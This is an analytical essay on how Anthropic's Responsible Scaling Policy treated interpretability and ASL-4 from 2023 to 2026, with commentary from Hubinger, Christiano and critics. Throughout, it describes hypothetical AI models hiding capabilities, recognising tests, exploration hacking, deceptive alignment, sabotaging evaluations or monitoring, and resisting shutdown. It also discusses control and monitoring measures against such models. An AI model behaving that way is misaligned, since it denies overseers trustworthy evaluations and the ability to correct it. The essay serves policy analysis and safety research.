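# Interpretability in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from the first version to the 2026 rewrite

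## The policy, its safety levels and its versions

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy lists the dangerous abilities Anthropic tests its models for and the protections it intends to have ready before it trains or releases a model with those abilities. The policy is voluntary, as Anthropic (2026) said when it announced the third version. The first version took effect on 19 September 2023. Near the end of that document, Anthropic guessed at a future risk level, ASL-4, and suggested that showing a model to be safe at that level might take progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The versions of October 2024 to May 2025 did not name interpretability. Anthropic brought it back, as a company goal, in the February 2026 rewrite.

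### A conditional promise

Under an RSP, if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place, and if Y is not ready, the developer stops training or holds back the release. Anthropic uses "scaling" to mean making models more capable, whether through more computing power or better algorithms. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause scaling or delay new models whenever scaling outpaced its ability to comply with its own safety procedures.

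The idea came from ARC Evals, a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano. Anthropic thanked the team in 2023 for "substantial advice and collaboration". ARC Evals later became independent and took the name METR, so the second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) names METR as the source of the framework. Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

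One advantage of the conditional form is that people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. The difficulty is that the developer has to judge whether the model can do X and whether Y is enough. Research on the inside of models is relevant because ordinary testing can lead to mistakes in both judgements.

Anthropic confined the policy to catastrophic risks. In 2023 it defined these as large-scale harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), omits the figures and gives existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples.

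The 2023 text describes two classes of risk. Deployment risks arise when people use a model. Containment risks arise from having one at all, since a thief could steal it or it could escape on its own during internal use. Version 2.0 replaced "containment" with "security", which Anthropic described as protection against unauthorised access, theft and compromise by malicious actors. That description does not clearly cover a model that escapes on its own. Anthropic did mention an AI system that "attempts to subvert the goals of its operators" as an example of a future risk for which it expected to refine the framework.

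### The AI Safety Levels

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, under which laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous pathogens. The first version of the policy defines three levels.

ASL-1 covers systems that clearly pose no risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's examples were a 2018 language model and a program that only plays chess, and it required no measures for such systems.

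ASL-2 covers models with early signs of dangerous abilities that are not yet of much practical use. For example, a model might give information about bioweapons that a search engine would not find, but too unreliably to help anyone. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model in September 2023, at this level and thought its competitors' models probably belonged there too. The ASL-2 measures included security against opportunistic attackers, a published description of each significant new model, and training the model to refuse harmful requests.

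A model reaches ASL-3 when it meets either of two conditions, immediately or after additional work costing less than 1% of the total training cost. The first is that access to the model substantially raises the risk that someone deliberately causes a catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already allow. The second is that the model shows an early ability to replicate autonomously, that is, to gather resources and survive on computer systems without human help. Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks for the second condition, each of which would take an expert roughly two to eight hours. One is to write a worm that spreads a language-model agent across undefended machines, and another is to plant a hidden behaviour in an open-source model. A model passes a task if it succeeds once in ten attempts, and meets the threshold if it passes half the tasks.

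For ASL-3, Anthropic promised security that would make criminals and other non-state attackers unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It could release the model only after world-class experts had spent many dozens of hours on each topic trying to get help with causing a catastrophe, and had failed.

Anthropic reasoned that anyone with the 1% budget could almost certainly train away a model's refusals, so refusals could not keep a model below ASL-3. The level therefore describes what a model knows and can do, not what it is inclined to do. The policy discusses a model's own aims in earnest only in its ASL-4 sketch.

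Anthropic would test its models for next-level abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and every three months. It set the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold margin before the level of real concern. If a test triggered before the next level's containment measures were finished, training had to stop. Version 2.0 lengthened the three-month interval to six months. It also removed the fixed margin, because Anthropic had concluded that evaluation science could not yet support a precise figure.

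The biosafety analogy is weaker for the upper ASLs because, unlike the pathogens at the highest biosafety levels, the systems they covered did not exist yet. Anthropic therefore defined ASL-2 and ASL-3, described ASL-4 only roughly, and promised to define each further level before reaching the one below it.

### What "ASL" names

Version 1.0, from 2023, used labels such as "ASL-3" in two ways. According to a footnote, "ASL-3" primarily meant a set of safety measures, but it was "colloquially useful" to speak of an ASL-3 model, meaning one whose abilities call for those measures. The body of the document relied on the colloquial use, even defining ASL-2 as "models that do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe".

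Version 2.0 narrowed the meaning of an ASL Standard to a set of safeguards and introduced two new terms. A Capability Threshold is an ability, specified in advance, that signals a need for stronger protection once a model has it. The Required Safeguards are the protections that a given threshold calls for. Anthropic could now require only part of a level's safeguards. A model able to help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons needed both the deployment and the security safeguards of ASL-3. For a model able to automate AI research, the stated minimum was the ASL-3 security safeguards, with more expected.

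Strictly speaking, the policy has had no category of "ASL-4 model" since October 2024. No single clause replaced the 2023 remarks about ASL-4 systems, and what became of them depends on what each threshold requires. The 2026 versions go further by keeping the ASL labels only for protections Anthropic already maintains. For future abilities, Anthropic considers a list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should be able to make.

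### Mechanistic interpretability

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation governed by billions of weights that training adjusts automatically. No programmer writes its rules, and looking at the weights does not reveal them. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by identifying the internal features and computations that produce it. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that represents something, such as a particular city or a mistake in a piece of code. Researchers look for features, trace how some give rise to others, and test their explanations by suppressing or amplifying a feature to see whether the output changes as predicted. The work is hard partly because a single unit of the network often helps represent several unrelated things, so the features are not neatly separated. Explanations usually cover selected behaviours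 and leave much of the model unexplained.

Behavioural tests, in which evaluators give a model inputs and judge its outputs, can miss a model that has aims its developers would reject and can tell a test from real use. Such a model does best by behaving well in the test, so its answers may be indistinguishable from those of a model without such aims, and running more tests that it can recognise does not help. Anthropic raised a narrower version of this worry in 2023, when it warned that a misaligned ASL-4 model might conceal its capabilities under some testing regimes. The worry now applies more directly to models in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that it is in a test, is more common than the company believes. Interpretability could help because a concealed aim or a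 recognition of the test might be detectable in the model's computation even when its answer seems harmless. But a search that finds nothing is reassuring only to the extent that the method would have detected such signs if they were there. Behavioural tests also remain informative, especially when evaluators make them hard to tell from ordinary use.

Anthropic was already working on interpretability before it published the first RSP. Chris Olah had studied the internals of neural networks at Google and OpenAI before co-founding the company. In March 2023, six months before the policy, Anthropic published *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay on its research strategy that described mechanistic interpretability as one of its main lines of work. The company hoped to one day audit models much as programmers review code, and either find what is unsafe or give strong grounds for trust, but it conceded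 that the problem was very difficult. The page of the first RSP that sketches ASL-4 links to that essay and to Transformer Circuits, the website where Anthropic's researchers publish their interpretability work.

### The versions, and who may change them

Anthropic revised the policy eight times between the first version and version 3.4 of July 2026. The dates and changes below come from the change log attached to version 3.4 and from Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026).

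| Version | Effective | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and left ASL-4 for later |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Reserved "ASL" for safeguards; introduced Capability Thresholds and Required Safeguards, with a new threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two; added a second CBRN threshold; dropped the promise to define the next ASL in advance |
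| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrote the policy; separated company plans from industry recommendations; introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold; stated that Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not oblige it to |
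| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; refined the rules for updates on individual models |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again; narrowed the guaranteed readership of fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees |

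The policy's version numbers are a poor guide to the importance of the changes. On its policy page, Anthropic calls version 2.1 a set of "minor updates" and mentions a new commitment to reconsider the thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. Only the change log makes clear that this commitment replaced the earlier promise to define each level ahead of time.

The basic procedure for amending the policy has changed little. In 2023, the board of directors had to approve any update after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. Neither version gives the Trust a veto over amendments. Anthropic must publish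 the new version on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences.

However, the board's approval covers less than it once did. The first version of the policy specified its evaluations, so replacing a test that turned out to be too cautious meant amending the document. Version 2.0 instead required Anthropic to show more generally that a model is far enough below each threshold. Anthropic explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. This is a reasonable answer to a practical problem, but it also moved the choice of tests out of the document that outsiders can read and compare.

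### Four grades of wording

Much of the dispute about what Anthropic promised turns on verbs. Four grades are worth keeping apart.

A commitment binds Anthropic for as long as the clause remains in the policy. Commitments are definite, so people can tell when the company breaks one. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval in the new version of the policy.

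The expectations in the policy are forecasts, so Anthropic breaks no promise if one turns out wrong. In version 2.0 Anthropic expected that models able to automate AI research would need security against theft by states, but at that point it required protection only against less capable attackers. In version 3.4 it expects to keep meeting its own industry-wide standard for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, although it "cannot make guarantees" against attackers who keep adapting.

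A goal is a target that Anthropic works towards and reports on. Anthropic describes the contents of the Frontier Safety Roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It does commit to keeping and publishing a Roadmap, but it could miss every target on the list and still comply with the policy, provided it acknowledged the misses. It also undertakes to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal merely because it cannot reach it.

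Speculation is a guess that Anthropic labels as a guess. In 2023, for example, it described its ideas about the higher safety levels as "likely to bear little resemblance to the final version". Such a passage is evidence of what the company then thought safety would require, but it creates no obligation that a later version could break.

The verb in a statement does not always determine its grade. "We will" normally marks a commitment, but version 3.4 has a column of company plans that draws partly on the Roadmap and phrases almost all of them as things Anthropic "will" do. According to a footnote, the column summarizes commitments made elsewhere and is not a source of additional plans, so an item from the Roadmap remains a goal when it appears there. The adjacent column lists recommendations for the whole industry, which fit none of the four grades because Anthropic writes that it "cannot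 commit to following them unilaterally".

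## What the 2023 texts said about interpretability and ASL-4

On 19 September 2023 Anthropic published the policy and a short announcement on its website. Both contain non-binding guesses about the evidence an ASL-4 model would require, but the guesses differ. Someone who reads only the announcement is likely to think Anthropic tied ASL-4 to interpretability more tightly than it did in the policy.

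### Two sentences from the same day

In the announcement, Anthropic said it had not yet written the ASL-4 measures, which "may require methods of assurance that are unsolved research problems today". As an example, it said researchers might use interpretability "to demonstrate mechanistically that a model is unlikely to engage in certain catastrophic behaviors". A mechanistic demonstration would infer what the model will or will not do from the features and computations inside the network, rather than from a record of good answers, however long.

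Near the end of the 2023 policy, under the heading "Early Thoughts on ASL-4 and Higher", Anthropic listed five things that ASL-4 might involve. One, labelled "Safety research", was enough progress in "interpretability, alignment training, and model evaluations" to make an "affirmative case" that its models "will not", on their own initiative, try to strategically undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. Alignment training means methods that steer a model towards the aims its developers intend. Model evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

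| | Announcement | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Research named | Interpretability, as an example | Interpretability, alignment training and model evaluations together |
| Form of the evidence | A mechanistic demonstration | An "affirmative case" |
| What Anthropic would have to show | The model is unlikely to engage in certain catastrophic behaviours | The models will not, on their own initiative, try to undermine safety measures or cause a catastrophe |
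| Hedge | "may require" | "a possible sketch" |

Read strictly, the policy's list means that Anthropic needed progress in all three fields, so interpretability was necessary but not enough on its own. However, the policy required only "sufficient" progress, meaning enough to support the case. If Anthropic could build a persuasive case mostly from training methods and tests, a modest advance in interpretability would be enough. The words "such as" in the announcement also leave room for any other method that gives the same assurance. An outsider could not tell from either wording how much interpretability would have been enough.

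A gap in a mechanistic demonstration leaves the conclusion unproved, whereas a case is an argument that can draw on several kinds of evidence, so a weakness in one may matter little if the others hold. This makes a case easier to assemble, but somebody has to judge whether the whole argument is persuasive. In 2023 Anthropic did not say who would judge this or by what standard, apart from a remark about outside audits.

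The policy is more demanding than the announcement in one respect, because Anthropic would have to show that models "will not" try something, not just that a model is "unlikely" to do it. The policy's claim is also narrower. It concerns only what models attempt on their own, which leaves out accidents and misuse by users, whereas the announcement's "catastrophic behaviors" might well include helping a terrorist. The policy also covers attempts to undermine safety measures, which the announcement does not mention. This addition is useful because a model that quietly weakened its developers' monitoring would not yet have done any visible harm.

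The phrase "affirmative case" was therefore part of the policy from the beginning, and was not introduced later as a replacement for interpretability. In 2023, interpretability was one of the means of making such a case. Anthropic later gave the phrase a central place, in the versions that called for an affirmative case about misaligned goals.

The same idea appears in the opening pages of the 2023 policy, outside the speculative part. Anthropic wrote there that complying with the higher levels might take research breakthroughs "to give affirmative evidence of a model's safety", which it described as "generally not possible today". It distinguished this from showing that red-teamers, who attack a system as an adversary would, had failed to draw out dangerous behaviour. The ASL-3 rule for releasing a model relies on the second kind of evidence. Immediately after the sentence on affirmative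 evidence, Anthropic commits to pausing scaling. So although the list of sciences was a guess, one of Anthropic's firmest promises covered the more general idea that some levels might need positive evidence and that scaling would wait for it.

### The rest of the sketch

Anthropic guessed that a model would reach ASL-4 in one or more of three ways. It might become the main threat to national security in some important field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, rather than one contributor among several. It might be able to copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely, unless people made a focused effort to stop it. Or its weights might massively boost a malicious AI programme that obtained them. The sketched measures were the same for all three, so Anthropic would have needed an affirmative case about a model's own conduct even if the model had reached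 ASL-4 only because it was useful to terrorists.

Besides safety research, Anthropic listed four items:

- **Security.** Stealing the model should be prohibitively costly for states, even with help from a significant number of employees "and the model itself". Anthropic mentioned the physical standards that intelligence agencies use and software protection fit for Top Secret material. It expected the work to need novel research and several years of planning.
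- **Evaluations.** Measuring what ASL-4 models can really do might be extremely hard, because nobody can easily predict what many cooperating AIs with significant resources would achieve. Evaluators should also ask whether the model could systematically undermine the evaluation, "if it had reason to do so".
- **Automated harm detection.** Software should watch all use of the model, inside and outside the company, for attempts to cause harm, to copy the weights out or to change training runs. An alarm should trigger a shutdown procedure, and red-teamers should confirm that the model cannot do harm faster than the system can catch it.
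- **External verification.** Outside audits should make it possible to verify these measures, because an ASL-4 developer imposes risks on people who have no part in its decisions.

In three of these items, Anthropic allowed for a model that works against its developer by helping someone steal it, sabotaging tests, or tampering with training. Good security and monitoring would limit what such a model could do, but only the affirmative case would give reason to think that the model was not an adversary. Anthropic did not say whether strong monitoring could make up for a weak affirmative case.

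It also left open when the case would be due. The 2023 policy required containment measures to be ready before training continued, and deployment measures before use. Anthropic introduced the five items as a guess at "the right containment or deployment measures" and did not say which were which. An affirmative case required for containment would have to exist before Anthropic fully trained the model, when interpretability researchers might have little to examine, whereas one required for deployment could wait until the model was finished.

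Anthropic said that it was too early to define ASL-4 "with any confidence", that it was speculating "only to give a flavor of our current thinking", that its ideas would probably change a lot as ASL-4 came nearer, and that the final version would probably look very different. Given these caveats, the sketch can't be read as a promise to solve interpretability before building ASL-4 models, though it can still be used as evidence of what the company thought the problem was.

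### From gameable tests to evidence inside the model

Neither text contains a full argument for placing interpretability at ASL-4 in particular. One can assemble such an argument from remarks in the policy and from the writing of Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic research scientist who helped draft the policy.

Up to ASL-3, much of the reassurance about a model comes from what it cannot do. If Claude 2 cannot replicate itself or give real help with a weapon, there is no need to ask whether it would. Anthropic guessed that an ASL-4 model would outdo the best humans in some key areas of concern, so the question becomes whether the model would use its abilities. *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023) distinguishes capabilities evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it were trying, from safety evaluations, which test under what circumstances it would actually try.

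Hubinger thought that evaluators could already do capabilities evaluations reliably, with careful engineering and fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). If a model is holding back or lacks practice, training it on the task pushes it to show what it can do. Fine-tuning does not work this way for evaluating a model's inclinations. Training a model to seek power reveals little about whether it would have done so otherwise, and training it not to may remove the inclination or only teach the model to hide it better.

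The remaining option is to watch how the model behaves when nobody has pushed it either way, but good behaviour proves little if the model can recognise the test. Evaluators therefore also need evidence about the computation behind the behaviour. Hubinger had reached this conclusion before Anthropic published its policy, arguing in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (Hubinger, 2023) that evaluating alignment probably needs "mechanistic, understanding-based evaluations", while behavioural ones would probably be enough for capabilities.

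In the policy, Anthropic was more pessimistic than Hubinger about measuring capabilities, which he considered manageable. It warned that a misaligned model might conceal its abilities and that an ASL-4 model might undermine an evaluation. A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* raised a similar doubt, listing "exploration hacking" among the ways capability tests could eventually fail. In exploration hacking, a model avoids the successful strategy during fine-tuning, so training cannot reinforce it. The commenter did not expect this to happen yet, but guessed that it would surprise evaluators when it first did.

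This argument establishes a need without showing that interpretability can meet it. To show that a model will not do something, researchers have to cover all the ways it might, but interpretability work typically explains selected behaviours. The policy's broader wording is therefore more realistic. Suppose a developer has a training method that usually produces the intended aims, a set of tests that are hard to recognise, and tools that detect some forms of deception in the network. A dangerous model would have to get past all three. The combination is strongest when its parts fail for different reasons. A hundred behavioural tests may all fail because the model recognises tests, and evidence from inside the model is valuable because it need not share that weakness.

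In the comments on Hubinger's post, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued for an alternative to interpretability: using what he called control-based countermeasures to show that an AI would fail to cause a disaster even if it tried. He thought theory and interpretability were unlikely to settle, within the next several doublings of total research effort, what an AI would try to do. He thought control might support "barely acceptable" safety arguments for AI systems of roughly human level, by which he meant a 1–5% chance of doom per year. The automated detection and shutdown procedure in Anthropic's sketch belongs to the same approach and needs no interpretability. If he was right, it was the most achievable item in the sketch.

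### Pausing as a reason to do the research

Anthropic intended the policy to encourage the safety research it still needed. Once a triggered test has halted training, the company can make a more capable model only by finishing the next level's safety measures, which gives it a commercial reason to do the research. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that this "directly incentivizes" it to deal with the safety problems, because doing so would "unlock further scaling". Meanwhile, the company could use its strongest permitted models to help develop the missing protections. Anthropic hoped that if other leading developers adopted similar policies, firms would compete to solve safety problems in a "race to the top".

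At ASL-4, the policy would have given Anthropic an incentive to work on interpretability, alignment training and evaluations at the same time. Before selling a more powerful Claude, Anthropic would have had to learn enough to argue that the model was not working against the company.

Some practical commitments suggest that Anthropic took the possibility of a pause seriously. It promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause in training or a long delay before release, and to keep supplying its partners with models that had already passed. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which Anthropic wrote in response to the British government, called the commitment to pause perhaps "the most notable aspect" of the policy.

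Under a footnote to the 2023 policy, Anthropic also measures a model's risk against a baseline that leaves out other advanced AI systems. This was meant to avoid a "race to the bottom", in which each company uses the others' dangerous models to justify its own. The policy makes an exception for an extreme emergency in which AI would help in the defence, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary commercial competition falls far short of that. In such an emergency, Anthropic would consult governments and publish its reasons as far as possible.

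People have since disagreed about how firm the promise was. A later comment on *RSPs are pauses done right* quotes an interview with Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after the first version and worked on the policy. He said that a promise to pause whatever other companies were doing "was never the intent" of such policies. The commenter cited the 2023 footnote in reply. The wording of the first version better supports the commenter, since the pause commitment carries no condition about competitors and the emergency exception is narrow. Karnofsky may still be right about what some of the people who developed the idea intended. The board could also amend the policy, so the promise depended on Anthropic's willingness to leave it unchanged.

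The incentive has another weakness, especially for ASL-4. A company that cannot scale until it meets a standard has a reason to meet it, but also a reason to write an easy one. Anthropic had already written much of the ASL-3 standard, but it would write the ASL-4 standard later, when it had more to lose by making it strict.

### What Amodei and Hubinger said that autumn

Six weeks after the policy came out, Anthropic's chief executive combined the announcement's idea with the policy's. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) told government representatives in Britain that ASL-4 would probably require "a detailed and precise understanding of what is going on inside the model" to make an "affirmative case" that the model is safe.

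This statement is stronger than either September text. It replaces "may" with "likely", omits alignment training and evaluations, and extends the case to safety in general. His words are some evidence of intent, because he had devised the ASL system, written several drafts of the policy from scratch and spent 10–20% of his time on it for three months. But he was also summarizing the policy for listeners in a few minutes. The speech did not change the policy, which the board had approved.

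Amodei also listed interpretability among the teams that had needed to "greatly ramp up hiring" to give Anthropic a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3, although none of the policy's ASL-3 measures involves interpretability. He may have been thinking of preparation for ASL-4, or of research that would help more generally. Either way, his remark suggests that the policy had some effect on staffing well before any pause. He advised other companies to make clear internally that missing a deadline under such a policy would delay training and products.

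Hubinger went further than Amodei. His post of 14 October 2023 has a five-step story of how policies like Anthropic's could end well:

1. Developers commit to stop scaling at certain capability levels and to resume only when they meet safety targets. While models are weak, tests of capability do most of the work, and everyone states openly that nobody yet knows what would show a model capable of a takeover to be safe.
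2. Governments turn these commitments into hard regulation.
3. By the time regulators need to write down the safety targets, researchers have worked out how to test whether a developer understands its model well enough to rule out deceptive alignment. In this scenario a model behaves well in training and testing because doing so serves some other aim.
4. Governments make those tests mandatory for models that could attempt a takeover.
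5. Developers then either solve mechanistic interpretability well enough to pass, or "get blocked on scaling until mechanistic interpretability is solved", which forces them to move resources into it.

Interpretability is a gate here, unlike in Anthropic's own texts, and the tests also differ. An "understanding-based" evaluation, as Hubinger (2023) described it in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, examines how well the developer understands what kind of model its training has produced, and why. He worried that regulators might settle on behavioural testing by an outside auditor, and that if passing such tests came to mean a model was safe, developers would lose their reason to check for deception.

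Hubinger called this one possible route to success and did not expect it to happen by default. In his replies on *RSPs are pauses done right*, he said he was speaking for himself. His story was not Anthropic's plan, though he had helped draft the policy and the fifth step carries the September incentive to its conclusion.

The second step turned out to be the weak one. At the start of 2025, a commenter on the post argued that voluntary policies were unlikely to make any company pause on its own until it reached a reasonable level of safety, and that durable regulation no longer looked likely in time. He thought the title was wrong about voluntary policies but might be roughly right about government-enforced ones. Hubinger correctly replied that regulation had been part of the argument all along, but Anthropic's policy had to work without it.

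### Objections and replies

Critics in 2023 mostly accepted that understanding a model's internals would be valuable, but they doubted that a company policy missing the important part would lead to that understanding.

Some complained that Anthropic said too little about ASL-4. One commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* thought the policy acceptable as an outline but found that it "doesn't actually make any interesting claims yet". He wanted tentative ASL-4 tests and Anthropic's best safety plan using existing science, with an explanation of why that plan would not be good enough, but he found a bulleted list. The request was reasonable. Anthropic could have described, without promising anything, what kind of interpretability result would count towards an affirmative case, but its sketch named the field without describing such a result.

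A critic in the same discussion feared that the policy would lead policymakers to believe that companies knew how to scale safely. The critic described a "motte-and-bailey", in which someone benefits from a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. In the critic's view, a good policy would name particular tests, the scores that would halt scaling, and safeguards with reasons to think they would work. Another participant replied that writing such a policy was a hard open problem, and that Anthropic and ARC were not being reckless in failing to solve it. The critic agreed that it was hard but said Anthropic and ARC should have called the commitments clearly insufficient and asked governments to step in. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023) argued more harshly that the framework lacked core components of ordinary risk management and allowed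 "overselling while underdelivering".

Paul Christiano, whose team had originated the idea of responsible scaling policies, defended it in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He thought that even a preliminary policy like Anthropic's reduced risk, because it created urgency about protective measures and made a pause more likely if those measures were late. He agreed that voluntary policies could not replace regulation. His argument is a better reply to the charge that such policies are useless than to the charge that they are oversold, since a policy may create urgency inside a company while falsely reassuring people outside it.

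Another commenter on Hubinger's post feared that the demand for concrete proposals would lead researchers to measure whatever was easy to measure and mistake the result for understanding. The commenter gave the example of neuroscientists who record reaction times and brain activity while changing the number of green blocks on a screen, and call the relationship "attention" without knowing what attention is. Hubinger replied that he shared the concern. He said that concrete capability tests were already possible but concrete safety tests were not, and that a good policy should state this openly by leaving an "explicitly empty hole" where the safety tests would go. The concern also applies to interpretability, perhaps with more force, because a list of labelled features could be mistaken for an understanding of a model long before it was one.

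Hubinger's reason for wanting interpretability is clearest in his exchange with Joe Collman, another participant. Collman argued that passing tests for every known problem would not be enough, because an unforeseen problem could still be catastrophic. Hubinger agreed and said this was why he was optimistic about understanding-based tests, which would require a developer to understand its model well enough that "you'd know if there were anything wrong". This is a good reply in principle, but it sets a much higher standard. A developer could not meet it by searching for signs of known kinds of deception. The developer would need something close to a complete account of the model, and nobody had a way to check whether such an account was complete.

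Supporters of an immediate pause disagreed with Anthropic about who should carry the burden of proof. Earlier in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. One defender of the letter, commenting on *RSPs are pauses done right*, wanted scaling to stop at once and resume only after an "affirmative demonstration" that the risk had gone. Anthropic's policy lets scaling continue until a test is triggered, and requires affirmative evidence only at the higher levels. Hubinger answered that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and could push for the policies to include that condition. Another commenter wanted scientists to have a much clearer idea of how to build such systems safely before a pause ended, but said that nobody could yet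 turn this condition into a benchmark, a difficulty that Anthropic's sketch of ASL-4 shared.

Collman also objected that Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 later instead of defining it at once. He wrote that waiting gives the impression that a company will choose the strictest standard it can meet while still scaling, when it should choose one that is clearly sufficient for safety. Hubinger replied that a standard written in 2023 would have been "easily game-able", because a developer could have satisfied any existing measure of understanding without really understanding its model. He preferred an acknowledged gap to a bad test that everyone would later treat as the real one. Both concerns were reasonable, and which mattered more would depend on whether Anthropic defined ASL-4 in time.

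## The promise to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. It stated this deadline several times in the first version of the policy and once in the announcement, but the wording and the amount of work promised vary. Anthropic withdrew the promise in March 2025. Less than two months later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated the ASL-3 protections, and it had still written almost nothing about what the ASL-4 protections would be.

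### Six wordings of one promise

Anthropic put off defining the higher levels because it thought definitions written all at once "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". The table lists what it said it would define later, and by when.

| Place in the 2023 texts | What Anthropic would define | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, outline of the framework | "ASL-4" | "by the time we reach ASL-3" |
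| Policy, list of initial commitments | ASL-4 evaluations | Before first training ASL-3 models |
| Policy, summary table of the levels | ASL-4 capabilities and warning-sign evaluations | Before training ASL-3 models |
| Policy, ASL-3 containment measures | ASL-4 capabilities and protocols for warning-sign evaluations | Before first training ASL-3 models |
| Policy, response to a triggered test | The next safety level, with its containment measures in place | Before resuming training of a model close to that level |
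| Announcement | ASL-4 measures | Before reaching ASL-3 |

A warning-sign evaluation is a test that triggers somewhat before a model has the dangerous ability itself.

These wordings cover three different pieces of work. To define ASL-4 capabilities, Anthropic would have to describe the abilities that make a model need ASL-4 protection, which might take a paragraph. To define the evaluations, it would have to turn that description into tests, with tasks, pass marks and methods for drawing out a model's full ability. The ASL-4 measures are the protections: security, monitoring and whatever evidence about a model's own conduct Anthropic would demand.

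In the announcement, Anthropic promised to write the ASL-4 measures and, in the same sentence, guessed at the place of interpretability in them. Keeping that promise would have required it to decide, before reaching ASL-3, whether the guess still stood. Anthropic could have kept a promise about evaluations alone without mentioning interpretability again.

The deadlines differ less than they seem to. Anthropic explained that "before we first train ASL-3 models" meant "before continuing training beyond when ASL-3 evaluations are triggered". Because it set those evaluations to trigger early, the deadline would fall before any model had fully reached ASL-3, and during training, possibly months before a release.

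On a plain reading of the policy, Anthropic could not train past ASL-3 without a description of ASL-4. It had listed the definition of ASL-4 capabilities among the ASL-3 containment measures, alongside the protections against theft, and had promised to have those measures in place before training a model that needed them. In its statement for the British AI Safety Summit, Anthropic called the policy "a formal directive of its board".

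### What "define" would have obliged

The passages in the body of the policy are consistent if the measures could come later than the tests. Suppose that before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had written only a description of ASL-4 abilities and a set of warning-sign tests, and a later model triggered one of the tests. If Anthropic then judged the model to be close to ASL-4, it could not resume training until it had defined the level, updated the policy and put the containment measures in place. This rule would add little if Anthropic already had to define every part of the level before training an ASL-3 model. On this reading, the abilities and tests were due one level ahead, and the measures were due before training went past the warning signs.

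The opening statement of the promise supports a broader reading. In one sentence, Anthropic said that it would define ASL-2 and ASL-3 "now" and ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. For ASL-3, it then supplied a description of dangerous abilities, along with containment and deployment measures. The tests were the least finished part, with five placeholder tasks for autonomy and only a plan to develop misuse tests with outside experts. If "define" meant the same thing for both levels, Anthropic had promised a full set of ASL-4 measures.

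The narrower reading is the safer account of what the policy required of Anthropic. When Anthropic spelled out the promise under the label "ASL-4 iterative commitment", it named only evaluations, and a specific clause normally governs a general one. The board also approved the policy but not the announcement. Still, Anthropic wrote "our commitment" in the announcement, and anyone who read only that page had good reason to expect the measures.

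### Version 2.0: thresholds still to come

In the October 2024 rewrite, Anthropic dropped all of these wordings. It said instead that it was "currently working on defining any further Capability Thresholds" that would call for ASL-4 safeguards, and promised to update the policy with them, but gave no date. It warned that the update might not cover every risk, since it would prioritize abilities likely to emerge earlier.

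A deadline for defining ASL-4 survived indirectly. Once a model needed ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic had to confirm through a follow-up assessment that the model did not also need ASL-4 safeguards. Anthropic would assess the model against the "forthcoming" thresholds before deploying it, so it had to write the ASL-4 thresholds before it could release a model under ASL-3.

This was weaker than the 2023 promise in two ways. Anthropic no longer had to draw up ASL-4 tests in advance, although the assessment itself would involve tests. The deadline probably moved later. One sentence in version 2.0 ties the follow-up assessment only to deployment, while another makes it a condition of "deploying and training" models above an ASL-3 threshold. Even under the stricter sentence, Anthropic could do the assessment after a model had crossed the threshold, as part of upgrading its protections. In 2023 it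 had promised to define ASL-4 before training went that far.

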